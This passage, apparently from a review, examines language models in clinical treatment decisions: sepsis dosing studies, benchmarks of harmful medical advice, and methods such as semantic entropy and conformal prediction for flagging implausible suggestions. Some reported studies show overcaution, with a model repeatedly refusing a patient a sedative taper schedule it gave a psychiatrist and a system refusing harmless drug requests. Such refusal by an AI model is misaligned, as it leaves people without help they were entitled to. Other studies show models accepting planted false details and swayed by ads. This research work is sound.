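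These methods are standard for policies learned from hospital records, including some that language models help to design. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the reward function, the formula a learning algorithm uses to score changes in a patient as good or bad. They tested it on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. The resulting policies scored 77%, 67% and 60% higher than clinicians by importance sampling, but these percentages have no direct clinical meaning because they depend on where the scale's zero lies. Clinicians reviewed the patient measurements the language model had selected for the formula, an important check because an error in the formula could affect every patient's treatment.

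### Language models that choose sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Two studies from 2026 let a language model choose the doses every four hours. Both used five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, giving 25 combinations. The model could therefore pick a dangerous dose but not invent a drug, so neither study tests that kind of hallucination.

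In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate clinicians. From a patient's measurements, it gave a probability for each of the 25 combinations. For each decision, the system drew eight suggestions from those probabilities. A separate numerical model, trained on patients' survival, picked the one with the best predicted outcome, preferring suggestions on which its two internal estimates roughly agreed.

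This design limits how far the system can depart from clinicians' habits. Drawing eight suggestions raises the probability of any combination at most eightfold, so a dose that the language model would suggest 1% of the time reaches a patient at most 8% of the time. Very unusual doses are therefore rare but still possible.

The researchers used records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients, and kept 500 patients for testing. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for each four-hour step.

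| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model without extra training | 0.181 | 0.308 |
| Language model trained to imitate clinicians | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| The same, with selection among eight suggestions | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Small numerical network, with the same selection | 0.880 | 0.711 |

The full system scored 0.214 higher than clinicians on the doubly robust estimate (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). The language model was not the source of the gain, since a small numerical network that imitated clinicians did just as well when followed by the same selection step. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this and present the language model's contribution as making the system's inputs and outputs readable. On its own, without training on clinicians' decisions, the language model scored below them. A larger version, with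 14 billion parameters, came close to matching them.

The size of the gain is also hard to believe. With about ten decisions per patient, the average score would be about 0.92 if everyone survived, so a score of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients died. In fact, 15% of the test patients died. Better doses of fluids and vasopressors are unlikely to prevent most deaths from sepsis. Pei and colleagues caution that their values are not estimates of mortality.

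Much of the problem comes from the small effective sample size, which for the full system was 1.9 patients out of 500. A single patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers had also capped the weights, which affected 47% of decisions. Some of the other estimates were impossible. A version without the preference for agreement scored 1.022 on a scale that ends at 1, and a policy that chose doses at random scored −1.498. The confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300 does not reflect all of this uncertainty, because its calculation assumes the fitted models are correct.

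Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the system, and Pei and colleagues count its agreement with the doubly robust estimate as evidence. This evidence is fairly weak, because the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted predictions and any bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment would affect both methods.

The test was more stable at a second hospital, Peking University Third Hospital, where 34% of 571 patients died. The researchers evaluated only the vasopressor dose there, and they blended each policy with the clinicians' own choices to keep the weights under control. The system's advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it may have had no advantage. A random policy blended in the same way scored exactly the same as the clinicians, which suggests that the test could detect only large differences.

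In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) reported unsafe doses as well as estimated outcomes. They used 20,092 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and tested language models on 725 of them. Their system, SepsisAgent, proposes several doses, uses a simulator to predict the patient's response to each, and then decides. They trained it first on examples and then by letting it treat simulated patients.

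The table shows two of the study's three value estimates (higher is better) and the percentage of decisions that broke expert rules on extreme doses.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | Followed guidelines | Extreme underdosing | Extreme overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 94.8% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.13 | 6.59 | 80.6% | 0.66% | 2.18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.63 | 10.25 | 81.8% | 0.19% | 0.41% |
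| o3 | 8.32 | 9.17 | 90.6% | 0.72% | 1.57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.84 | 8.59 | 96.7% | 0.09% | 1.62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 | 96.4% | 1.19% | 2.58% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for the task | 7.79 | 7.34 | 78.0% | 0.62% | 2.13% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 98.0% | 0.08% | 0.14% |

Every general-purpose language model in the table scored above clinicians on both estimates of value but overdosed patients more often. Gemini 3 Flash followed the guidelines more closely than clinicians did, but gave extreme overdoses about 14 times as often. If such errors were independent, about 23% of its patients would receive at least one extreme overdose over ten decisions, compared with 2% of the clinicians' patients. Errors probably cluster in certain patients, so the true shares would be lower, but those patients would receive repeated overdoses. Anyone choosing a policy by its average estimated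 value would miss this risk.

Three earlier policies that learned doses directly from records, without a language model, also gave extreme overdoses in 1.0 to 2.3% of decisions. One likely reason is that an algorithm that maximises estimated value tends to select doses with few records, where estimation errors are largest.

The two sepsis studies also reached opposite results with nearly the same language model. Without extra training, Qwen3-4B scored far below clinicians in Pei and colleagues' study and well above them in this one. The studies used different databases, patient features and scoring formulas, and either result could be wrong. A finding that a language model "outperforms clinicians" on one such estimate is therefore weak evidence that it would do so on another.

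Access to the simulator did not reliably help. With o3, it slightly raised two of the three estimates of value, but it also raised extreme overdosing from 1.57% to 1.72%. When Wu and colleagues also added a short summary of the sepsis guidelines to the prompt, overdosing fell to 0.24%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the simulator and guidelines together cut overdosing from 2.58% to 1.16%, but they also lowered the doubly robust estimate of value from 8.17 to 4.49.

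SepsisAgent scored best on both value and safety. Its training penalised departures from the guidelines, so its 98% adherence partly reflects how well it learned to follow them. The rules on extreme doses were not used in training, so they are a more independent check. Its overdosing rate was 0.14%, compared with 0.19% for clinicians. Each patient's record covers at most 72 hours, or 18 decisions, so across 725 patients the difference is at most about seven doses.

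## Tests of medical advice: how often language models recommend the wrong treatment

In the sepsis studies, language models could choose only among 25 combinations of doses, but when a doctor asks for advice in plain text, a model can recommend any treatment and leave out any step. Researchers measure how often such advice is wrong by giving models written cases and comparing the answers with what doctors consider right.

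### Severe errors in specialist consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take next, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249. Three doctors rated each action from 1 (severely harmful if done) to 9 (severely harmful if left out), and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. A language model then matched each answer to the listed actions, and its matches agreed with doctors' matches about as well as the doctors' matches agreed with one another.

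The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across the systems, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest rates and did not differ significantly from one another. AMBOSS, which makes one of them, reports a rate of 2.9% for its tool. Doximity's *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the general models that Doximity's tool outscored, so the comparison includes models from 2026.

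These percentages measure potential harm, not observed harm to patients, and they may be too high for ordinary care. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and steps that an answer only implied were often graded as missing.

Older models did badly on harder cases. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, seven clinicians reviewed drug plans that four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, wrote for eight intensive care patients. Depending on the model, 16% to 57% of the plans included a life-threatening recommendation. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reported in January 2026 that the best of 31 models in an earlier round of NOHARM made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases. One case can contain several errors, so that figure is not directly comparable with the newer ones.

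A model's skill at diagnosis is a poor predictor of how good its treatment advice will be. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Reasoning scored 76% and Mistral 3 Large 54% for diagnosis on complex blood diseases, such as relapsed leukaemia, but their treatment scores were nearly equal, at 63% and 62%.

### Compared with doctors

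Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 American doctors in general fields. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors who used it still scored below the best language models working alone. Doctors who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. The scoring rewards completeness, which favours a model that lists every follow-up step over a doctor who takes some for granted.

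Other comparisons have conflicting results. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study of written cases from Kenya, clinicians' answers were rated 2.9 on average for fit with guidelines, while the language models' averages ranged from 4.3 to 4.7. Doctors did better in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which compared ward records for patients with acute poisoning. Out of 256 records each, reviewers found a high potential for harm in 8 by DeepSeek, 5 by ChatGPT and 2 by doctors. The paper gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference, but a standard chi-square test on those counts gives about 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance.

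*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists in a table further studies in which models matched or beat clinicians. Most of these studies used simulated cases, and the paper cautions that such results do not establish safety in real care. For a bandit, the model's advice should be compared with the treatment its first patients would otherwise receive, because advice that beats a randomly chosen treatment may still be worse than what their own doctor would have prescribed.

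### Harmful actions and missing steps

Errors of commission are harmful recommendations, such as a dangerous drug or dose, while errors of omission leave out something the patient needs. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. Their share was highest in the weakest models, so a severe error from a better model is more likely to be a harmful recommendation than one from a weaker model.

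One NOHARM case shows how reasonable a harmful recommendation can sound. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, which turned her blue and destabilised her blood pressure. She wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction, on the grounds that she had no alternatives. Its answer contained no invented facts and included careful monitoring, but the plan would have exposed her to the same drug again.

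Some omissions come from caution. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios in which a cautious answer could leave someone in danger. In one, a patient has a ten-day supply of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly, and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one every time when the question came from a psychiatrist. Across five models, answers to patients omitted more than answers to doctors did. A treatment system would normally word its questions as a clinician does, which should avoid some of these omissions. The omission rates do not apply to ordinary cases, because Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models.

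Omissions are also hard to count. Of 551 answers in which one grading method found a harmful omission, a second method found none in 477. Two doctors using the second method's scoring rules agreed with its grades about as well as they agreed with each other, so the methods disagree mostly because their rules differ. For example, refusing to help but referring the patient to someone who can counts as a serious omission under one set of rules and as a minor one, or none, under another.

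The balance between the two kinds of error changes with the task. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models came close to doctors in deciding who needed care but tended to send too many patients for it. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the care of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, and gave 30 models only the information available at each decision.

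| Stage of care | Decision quality out of 100, worst to best model | Cases that broke a safety requirement, median model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 57–95 | 22% |
| Staging | 9–56 | 88% |
| Treatment | 32–94 | 38% |

In staging, which means working out how far a cancer has spread, mistakes outnumbered omissions. Such mistakes could mislead a bandit even if the language model never recommends a treatment. The stage largely determines which treatment suits a patient, so it would be part of the bandit's context. A bandit that relied on a language model to extract the stage would record many patients' outcomes under the wrong one, and so misjudge how well treatments work at each stage.

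### Which errors a bandit could notice

A bandit can correct a bad choice among the drugs it is testing, provided that some patients take each one. Rare harms take longer to show up. A dose that kills one patient in 200 would take 200 patients on average to cause its first death, and a bandit that records only success or failure would count that death the same as any other failure.

A missing blood test is different because testing usually isn't one of the arms the bandit can choose. Suppose drug A helps 70% of patients and drug B helps 65%, but A needs regular blood tests to adjust the dose. If the language model's plans leave out the tests, A's success rate falls to 60%. The bandit learns that patients on A do worse and settles on B. Its measured regret stops growing, because B is better than A without the tests. But every later patient is 5 percentage points less likely to respond than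 they would be on A with the tests.

If the omission affects both drugs equally, the bandit's data will not reveal it. Suppose each plan leaves out a follow-up visit, and this lowers both success rates by 10 points, to 60% and 55%. The bandit still picks the better drug as usual, but ten more patients in every 100 fail to respond. To learn about the visit, it would need to treat "A with a visit" and "A without a visit" as separate arms. Doing this for every step a plan might omit would bring back the cold start, since each step doubles the number of arms.

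An outcome may also come too late or go unrecorded. *ClinicalMC* (2026) sorts 200 errors in care that ran over several stages. One type is failing to notice a small but important change, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result. This can delay a change of treatment. If the bandit records only whether the patient improved by the next visit, it may count the original treatment as a success before the delay does any harm.

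### Invented facts and false details

Severe-error counts combine hallucinated suggestions with other mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* counts hallucinations separately for a language model used in Kenyan clinics in 2024. Doctors checked 1,469 records and found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%), mostly drug names or abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At least 65 of those 115 records contained no hallucination, so a perfect hallucination detector would have missed more than half of them.

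Advice that follows guidelines is not necessarily sound either. In that review, 99% of the guidance fitted local guidelines. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care doctors reviewed advice on breathing support for 20 patients. The advice followed guidelines in 95% of cases, but the doctors agreed with it in only 65%. In three cases, they considered errors in the explanation clinically important.

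Models are much more likely to repeat a made-up detail that is already in the case. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one in each of 300 short cases, such as a nonexistent laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). Six models accepted and elaborated on the false detail 50% to 82% of the time, and a one-line warning in the prompt reduced the average from 66% to 44%. According to Respan's *Clinical AI hallucination*, a follow-up study found a rate of 65% for GPT-5, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o, though both models have since been superseded.

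A larger study tested 20 models on 3.4 million prompts, including hospital discharge notes with false information. According to a summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, models were most vulnerable to falsehoods written in an authoritative tone, and models with extra medical training did worse than general ones.

The planted-detail tests measure whether a model accepts a false statement, not whether it chooses the wrong treatment. They are relevant because hospital records contain mistakes. A wrong allergy or test result in the notes could distort both the model's advice and the bandit's context in the same direction, so agreement between the two would not show that the record was right.

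### The same mistake for every similar patient

An error rate of 2% can mean that every patient has a one in 50 chance of bad advice, or that one patient in 50 is certain to get it. Current models are closer to the second case than their averages suggest. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, from the health-technology company Cortico, uses 900 synthetic patients to test whether models recognise that a patient needs urgent attention. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of 20 models, although the next four were too close to separate from it. GPT-6 Astra missed 14 of 640 serious cases, or 2.2%, but Cortico also reports that 11 of those 14 were cases of pancreatic cancer. The model missed 44% of the 25 pancreatic cancer cases and 0.5% of the other serious cases.

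NOHARM gives broader evidence of the same problem. Doctors approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right treatment, such as an extra item of medical history. Scores on versions of the same case were correlated at 0.5 to 0.85, so a model that did badly on one version tended to do badly on the rest. By the usual formula for clustered data, 1,100 questions with that much correlation carry about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones.

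Doctors repeat their mistakes too, but patients in a region see many doctors with different habits. In a hospital that uses one language model, all patients get advice from the same model. For the bandit, a repeated mistake is worse than a random one because, as in the two-drug example, nobody receives the treatment whose results would reveal the mistake.

Every model's NOHARM score also fell on the variants, so irrelevant details do change some answers. Zhang and colleagues found that broad, open-ended questions lowered decision quality in all 30 models. Detailed checklists raised it, but the answers then contained more unsupported claims and broke more safety requirements. A bandit system would probably use one prompt for everyone, so any effect of the prompt's wording would become a constant bias.

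Advertising produced this kind of bias in an experiment with 12 models and 33 cases written by doctors. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of answers choosing it from 35% to 47.6%. If a system searched the web before advising, such an advertisement could lead it to favour the same drug for one patient after another.

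Differences between groups of patients are harder to measure. *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* describes a 2023 scenario in which ChatGPT offered weaker pain relief to a Black patient with chest pain than to a White one. The paper suggests that the model may have learned this from real prescribing, where the same disparity exists. One scenario with an old model is weak evidence about current models, but the mechanism remains plausible wherever the medical literature records unequal care or leaves a group out.

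Wrong guesses about small groups also take longer to correct. In the earlier example, a greedy rule gave the worse drug to about 40 patients before it overcame a wrong guess with a weight of 20. If the guess is wrong only for a group that makes up 5% of patients, and the bandit keeps a separate record for that group, about 800 patients will arrive before 40 from the group have been treated. If the bandit pools everyone's results instead, it may never correct the error. The same arithmetic applies to rare diseases, for which the model probably also had less training data.

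### From benchmark scores to η

None of these tests measures η, the most that following the advice can worsen any one patient's outcome. NOHARM scores the appropriateness of actions, and the cancer study scores compliance with a list of requirements. Pei and colleagues point out that language-model recommenders don't explicitly link their advice to outcomes, so η can't be determined from their answers alone.

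An average loss would not determine η either. An average loss of 0.03 successes could mean an η of 0.03, if every patient loses the same amount, or an η of 1, if 3% of patients each lose a whole success and the rest lose nothing.

More test cases would help estimate how often a model gives bad advice, but not how harmful that advice could be. If a model makes a severe error in three of 100 unrelated cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. If it makes none in n cases, the upper limit is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 cases and 0.03% for 10,000. Even a test with no severe errors doesn't rule out a disastrous recommendation for a patient unlike any in the test.

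A weaker guarantee can use these rates. Let ε be the share of consultations in which following the advice loses more than η. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, nobody can lose more than 1, so the expected loss over N consultations is

loss ≤ N × (η + ε).

Suppose a hospital caps consultations at 100, as in the earlier repair to LIBRA, and believes that the advice loses at most 0.05 for 97% of patients. The expected loss is then at most eight successes. If ε, the share of patients for whom the advice loses more than 0.05, could be as high as 8.5%, the limit rises to 13.5.

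The ε in this formula has to describe the patients for whom the bandit consults the model, who may not resemble those in a benchmark. LIBRA's confidence intervals are widest for patients with unusual features, because it has chosen treatments for few people like them. These patients may also be the least represented in the model's training data. Suppose treatment advice had the same pattern of errors as GPT-6 Astra's missed cases, 44% in one small group and 0.5% in everyone else. The average error rate in the benchmark would be 2.2%, but if that group made up a third of consultations, the error rate across consultations would be 15%.

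With ε at 3%, about three of the hospital's 100 patients would get advice that loses more than 0.05. The limit of eight lost successes already allows for each of these patients to lose the full benefit of treatment.

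## Detecting implausible suggestions before anyone acts on them

A hospital can avoid some of the harm from bad advice by checking each suggested treatment before a patient receives it. The check must identify implausible suggestions, which no specialist would defend for that patient, before the outcome is known. These include hallucinated suggestions, such as an invented drug or dose, and real drugs that the patient can't safely take. The bandit algorithm still chooses between reasonable drugs.

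### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 5% of a language model's suggestions are implausible, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 suggestions, 50 are implausible and 950 are sound, so the detector flags 40 implausible suggestions and 95 sound ones. That is 13.5% of all suggestions, and about 30% of the flags are correct. Of the 865 suggestions that the detector passes, 10 (about 1.2%) are still implausible.

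The detector removes most of the implausible suggestions, but it raises more than two false alarms for every correct flag. That ratio gets worse as language models improve and make fewer implausible suggestions. If only 1% of suggestions were implausible, the same detector would raise 99 false alarms for every 8 correct flags, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered exam questions in Spanish and English and made only four mistakes in each language. A rule that referred every answer with a probability below 90% to a person held back 37 answers in Spanish, three of them wrong, and 45 in English, four of them wrong. The rule caught seven of the eight mistakes, but more than nine in ten of the answers it held back were correct.

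### Checking against drug references

The most direct check is to look the suggestion up. Ordinary software can confirm that the drug exists, that doctors use it for the condition, and that the dose is within the usual range. It can then check the drug against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system that stores dose limits and other numerical rules in tables, and stores drug interactions in a linked network. The database behind *RxSafeBench* (2025), a test of medication safety, contains 6,725 contraindications, 28,781 drug interactions and 14,906 pairs of a drug and a condition it treats.

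Hospitals have long run such checks on doctors' prescriptions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% among inpatients. The checks are particularly well suited to hallucinated suggestions, because an invented drug has no entry and an invented dose is usually outside the range.

The check must take the patient into account. *MedGuardBench* (2026) gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with kidney disease or someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A language model may be a poor choice for this part of the check. The paper found that removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of medically trained models, which means they had been judging the drug without really checking it against the patient.

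Language models also tend to apply warnings that aren't relevant to the patient. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested models on a rule that older adults with severely reduced kidney function need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol. One question described a man whose kidneys were not impaired enough for the rule to apply. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, first reached the right answer, then changed it based on a general risk that tramadol might build up. Across the benchmark, models applied safety rules more reliably than they withdrew them when they didn't apply.

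*MDIA* (2026) reports the same weakness in practice. It cites a 2025 evaluation in the British health service in which a language model detected every case with a medication problem but fully resolved only 46.9% of them, mostly because it applied guidelines without considering the patient's circumstances. MDIA's own system checked drugs against the patient's condition when it wrote documents such as patient leaflets. Extending the check to every kind of task lowered the overall score by 13.8 points because the system began refusing harmless requests that mentioned a drug. The sample had only 50 cases, but a drop is plausible. Comparing a kidney test result with a threshold is simple arithmetic, which conventional code does the same way every time.

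A lookup cannot catch a drug that is permitted but wrong for the patient. When a language model recommended more nivolumab for the melanoma patient in NOHARM, the drug was right for her cancer, so a reference check would have flagged it only if someone had recorded her earlier reaction in a form the software could read. Lookups also miss omissions unless the rules list what each treatment requires, such as a blood test. An outdated database will flag a new drug because it has no entry for it, even though trials often test new drugs.

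### Asking the same question repeatedly

If a language model invents an answer, it may invent a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used this to develop a measure called semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The program sends the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. The entropy formula from the discussion of priors then measures the spread, with p as the share of answers in each group.

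If all ten answers recommend the same drug, the entropy is zero. If six recommend one drug, three another and one a third, it is 0.90. Ten different recommendations give 2.30, the maximum. A hospital would flag suggestions whose entropy is above some threshold.

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, tested this with GPT-4o on more than 1,600 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher on a measure of uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which is based on the probability the model assigned to its own wording.

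Specialists also checked 105 of the questions. When all ten answers had the same meaning, the answer was correct about 90% of the time. When they fell into two groups, the most common answer was correct only about 11% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a strong warning sign, even though the program grouped the answers perfectly for just 30% of questions. But about one unanimous answer in ten was wrong, and these errors get the lowest possible semantic entropy score.

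In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often a model's consistent answers are wrong. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, each question eight times. On questions from American medical licensing exams, it gave the same answer all eight times for 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those answers were wrong (100 out of 746). On a much harder set of expert questions, all eight answers agreed for 29% of questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but repeating the question still wouldn't expose the ones it made consistently.

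Semantic entropy does worst on widely shared misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on a general test built from such questions, and concludes that the method detects uncertainty rather than error. Arcanjo and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the spread of eight answers to set a prior's width and found it far too narrow.

High entropy can also occur when the model's suggestions are all reasonable. If two antibiotics suit a patient equally well, the model may recommend each of them half the time, and the detector will flag a choice that any specialist would accept. Entropy may also be a poor way to detect questions that leave out something important, such as the patient's age. In *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), semantic entropy performed close to chance at this task on medical questions, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62 across models and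 datasets.

### Conformal prediction

A language model can also attach a probability to each answer, but answers given a 90% probability may not be right 90% of the time. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared six models that return probabilities. Of the answers given a probability of at least 90%, 1.7% were wrong for the best model and 10.8% for the worst.

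Conformal prediction corrects for this by comparing the probabilities with past results. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The calibration step works like this:

1. Collect cases with known right answers that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
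3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, put every treatment with a score of 0.85 or less in the set. These are the treatments with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives four drugs probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two. A system could flag any suggestion outside the set and refer the patient to a doctor if the set contains several drugs.

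If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier cases, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is in the set. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied the method to medical exam questions, using 30% for calibration and the rest for testing. Accuracy was lower when sets were larger, so set size was a useful signal that a model should not answer.

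The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true rate for one hospital's threshold could easily be from about 83% to 95%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual statement of the guarantee may encourage clinicians to rely on samples that are too small.

#### When the hospital or the population changes

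The counting argument fails if new patients differ from the calibration cases, because their scores are then more likely to fall in some places than others. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, the sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but did so only 22% to 25% of the time for hospital patients from a different database. For these patients, two of the models nearly always returned a single answer, which looked certain but was wrong about three-quarters of the time.

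That is an extreme case. For subtypes of pancreatic cancer, *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* found a rate of about 85% against a target of 95% when its method moved between groups of patients, even with a statistical correction for the differences. Recalibrating on local cases works better. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 images from a new source brought the rate to 90.2% against a target of 90%. A hospital can do this only if it has local cases with known answers.

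A good average across hospitals can also hide poor results at some of them. If the sets contain the right answer for 80% of patients at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the average is 90%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of cancellation in predictions of death for 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 hospitals. Calibrating separately for patients with and without a particular measurement on record improved the pooled results. When each hospital was assessed separately, the improvement shrank for all three prediction models, and one model's results got worse.

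The calibration guarantee can fail even within a single hospital if the system keeps learning. LIBRA queries the language model only when its bandit is uncertain, and the patients who meet that condition change as data accumulate. Calibration on all patients, or on those who met the condition last year, would not be valid for those who meet it now.

#### What the guarantee covers

Exam questions have an answer key, but nobody knows which treatment would have worked best for each past patient, so researchers usually calibrate on what doctors prescribed. The guarantee then covers how often the set contains the doctor's choice, and it would hold even if the doctors were wrong.

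Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, took this approach with a language model and records from MIMIC-IV. They noted that missing a prescribed drug matters less if the set includes a closely related one. Their severity score uses the World Health Organization's classification of medicines, which branches from broad groups to specific ones. The score is 0 for an exact match, rises by 0.25 for each level between the two drugs, and reaches 1 if they have nothing in common. With average severity limited to 0.125, the measured average was 0.122 for new patients from the same hospital. They state that the guarantee does not extend to later periods or other sites.

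This score penalizes a set for leaving out drugs that belong in it, but not for including drugs that don't. Adding a drug can never worsen the score, and a set of every drug in the database would score a perfect zero. The method could help ensure that a doctor sees the right options, but it can't certify that every drug on the list is safe. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found a corresponding problem in diagnosis from cervical cell samples, where the sets reliably contained the right class but often also included unlikely ones.

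### A second model or a search for evidence

Another language model can review each suggestion, but it may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose the second model is wrong 5% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would approve only two or three of the 50 implausible suggestions in the earlier example. If it had learned the same mistake in 60% of cases, it would approve 30.

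*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make the same mistakes, and more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Replacing the reviewer with a better model may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that higher accuracy did not necessarily make errors more independent, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between models that tend to fail together. Using models' internal signals may not avoid this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 open models and found that classifiers trained on these signals shared errors at least as much as the written answers did.

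Reviewers also have the most trouble catching errors that are close to the correct answer. In *MedHallu* (2025), the invented medical answers that detector models missed were closer in meaning to the true answer than the ones they detected. A tenfold overdose should be easier to spot than a normal dose of a real drug meant for a slightly different disease.

Documents can supply information that neither model has. Wang and colleagues built a system that searched for documents contradicting a model's unanimous answer, then asked the model eight more times, showing it that evidence each time. Across three sets of questions, the majority changed for 14% to 27% of wrong answers and 3% to 6% of right ones. This exposed some errors that repeating the question could not, but most wrong answers kept their majority. The process took a median of nearly two minutes per question.

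The researchers then combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and chose a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 15%. On the licensing questions, the system answered 55% of the unanimous cases, and 9% of those answers were wrong. It would refer the other 45% to a clinician. When the researchers pooled two sets of questions for calibration, no threshold met the target because the two sets' error rates differed too much. A hospital that pooled cases from its specialties could have the same problem.

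A simpler use of documents is to require sources for each answer and check whether they support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Three doctors judged whether the cited sources supported the system's answers to 192 questions. The answers were correct 92.9% of the time when the sources supported them and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. On these figures, flagging every unsupported answer would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and falsely flagged 25 of the 168 right ones. About a third of the flags would have been correct, much as in the worked example, but nearly half of the errors would have been missed. The check also required doctors to read the sources.

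### Review by a clinician

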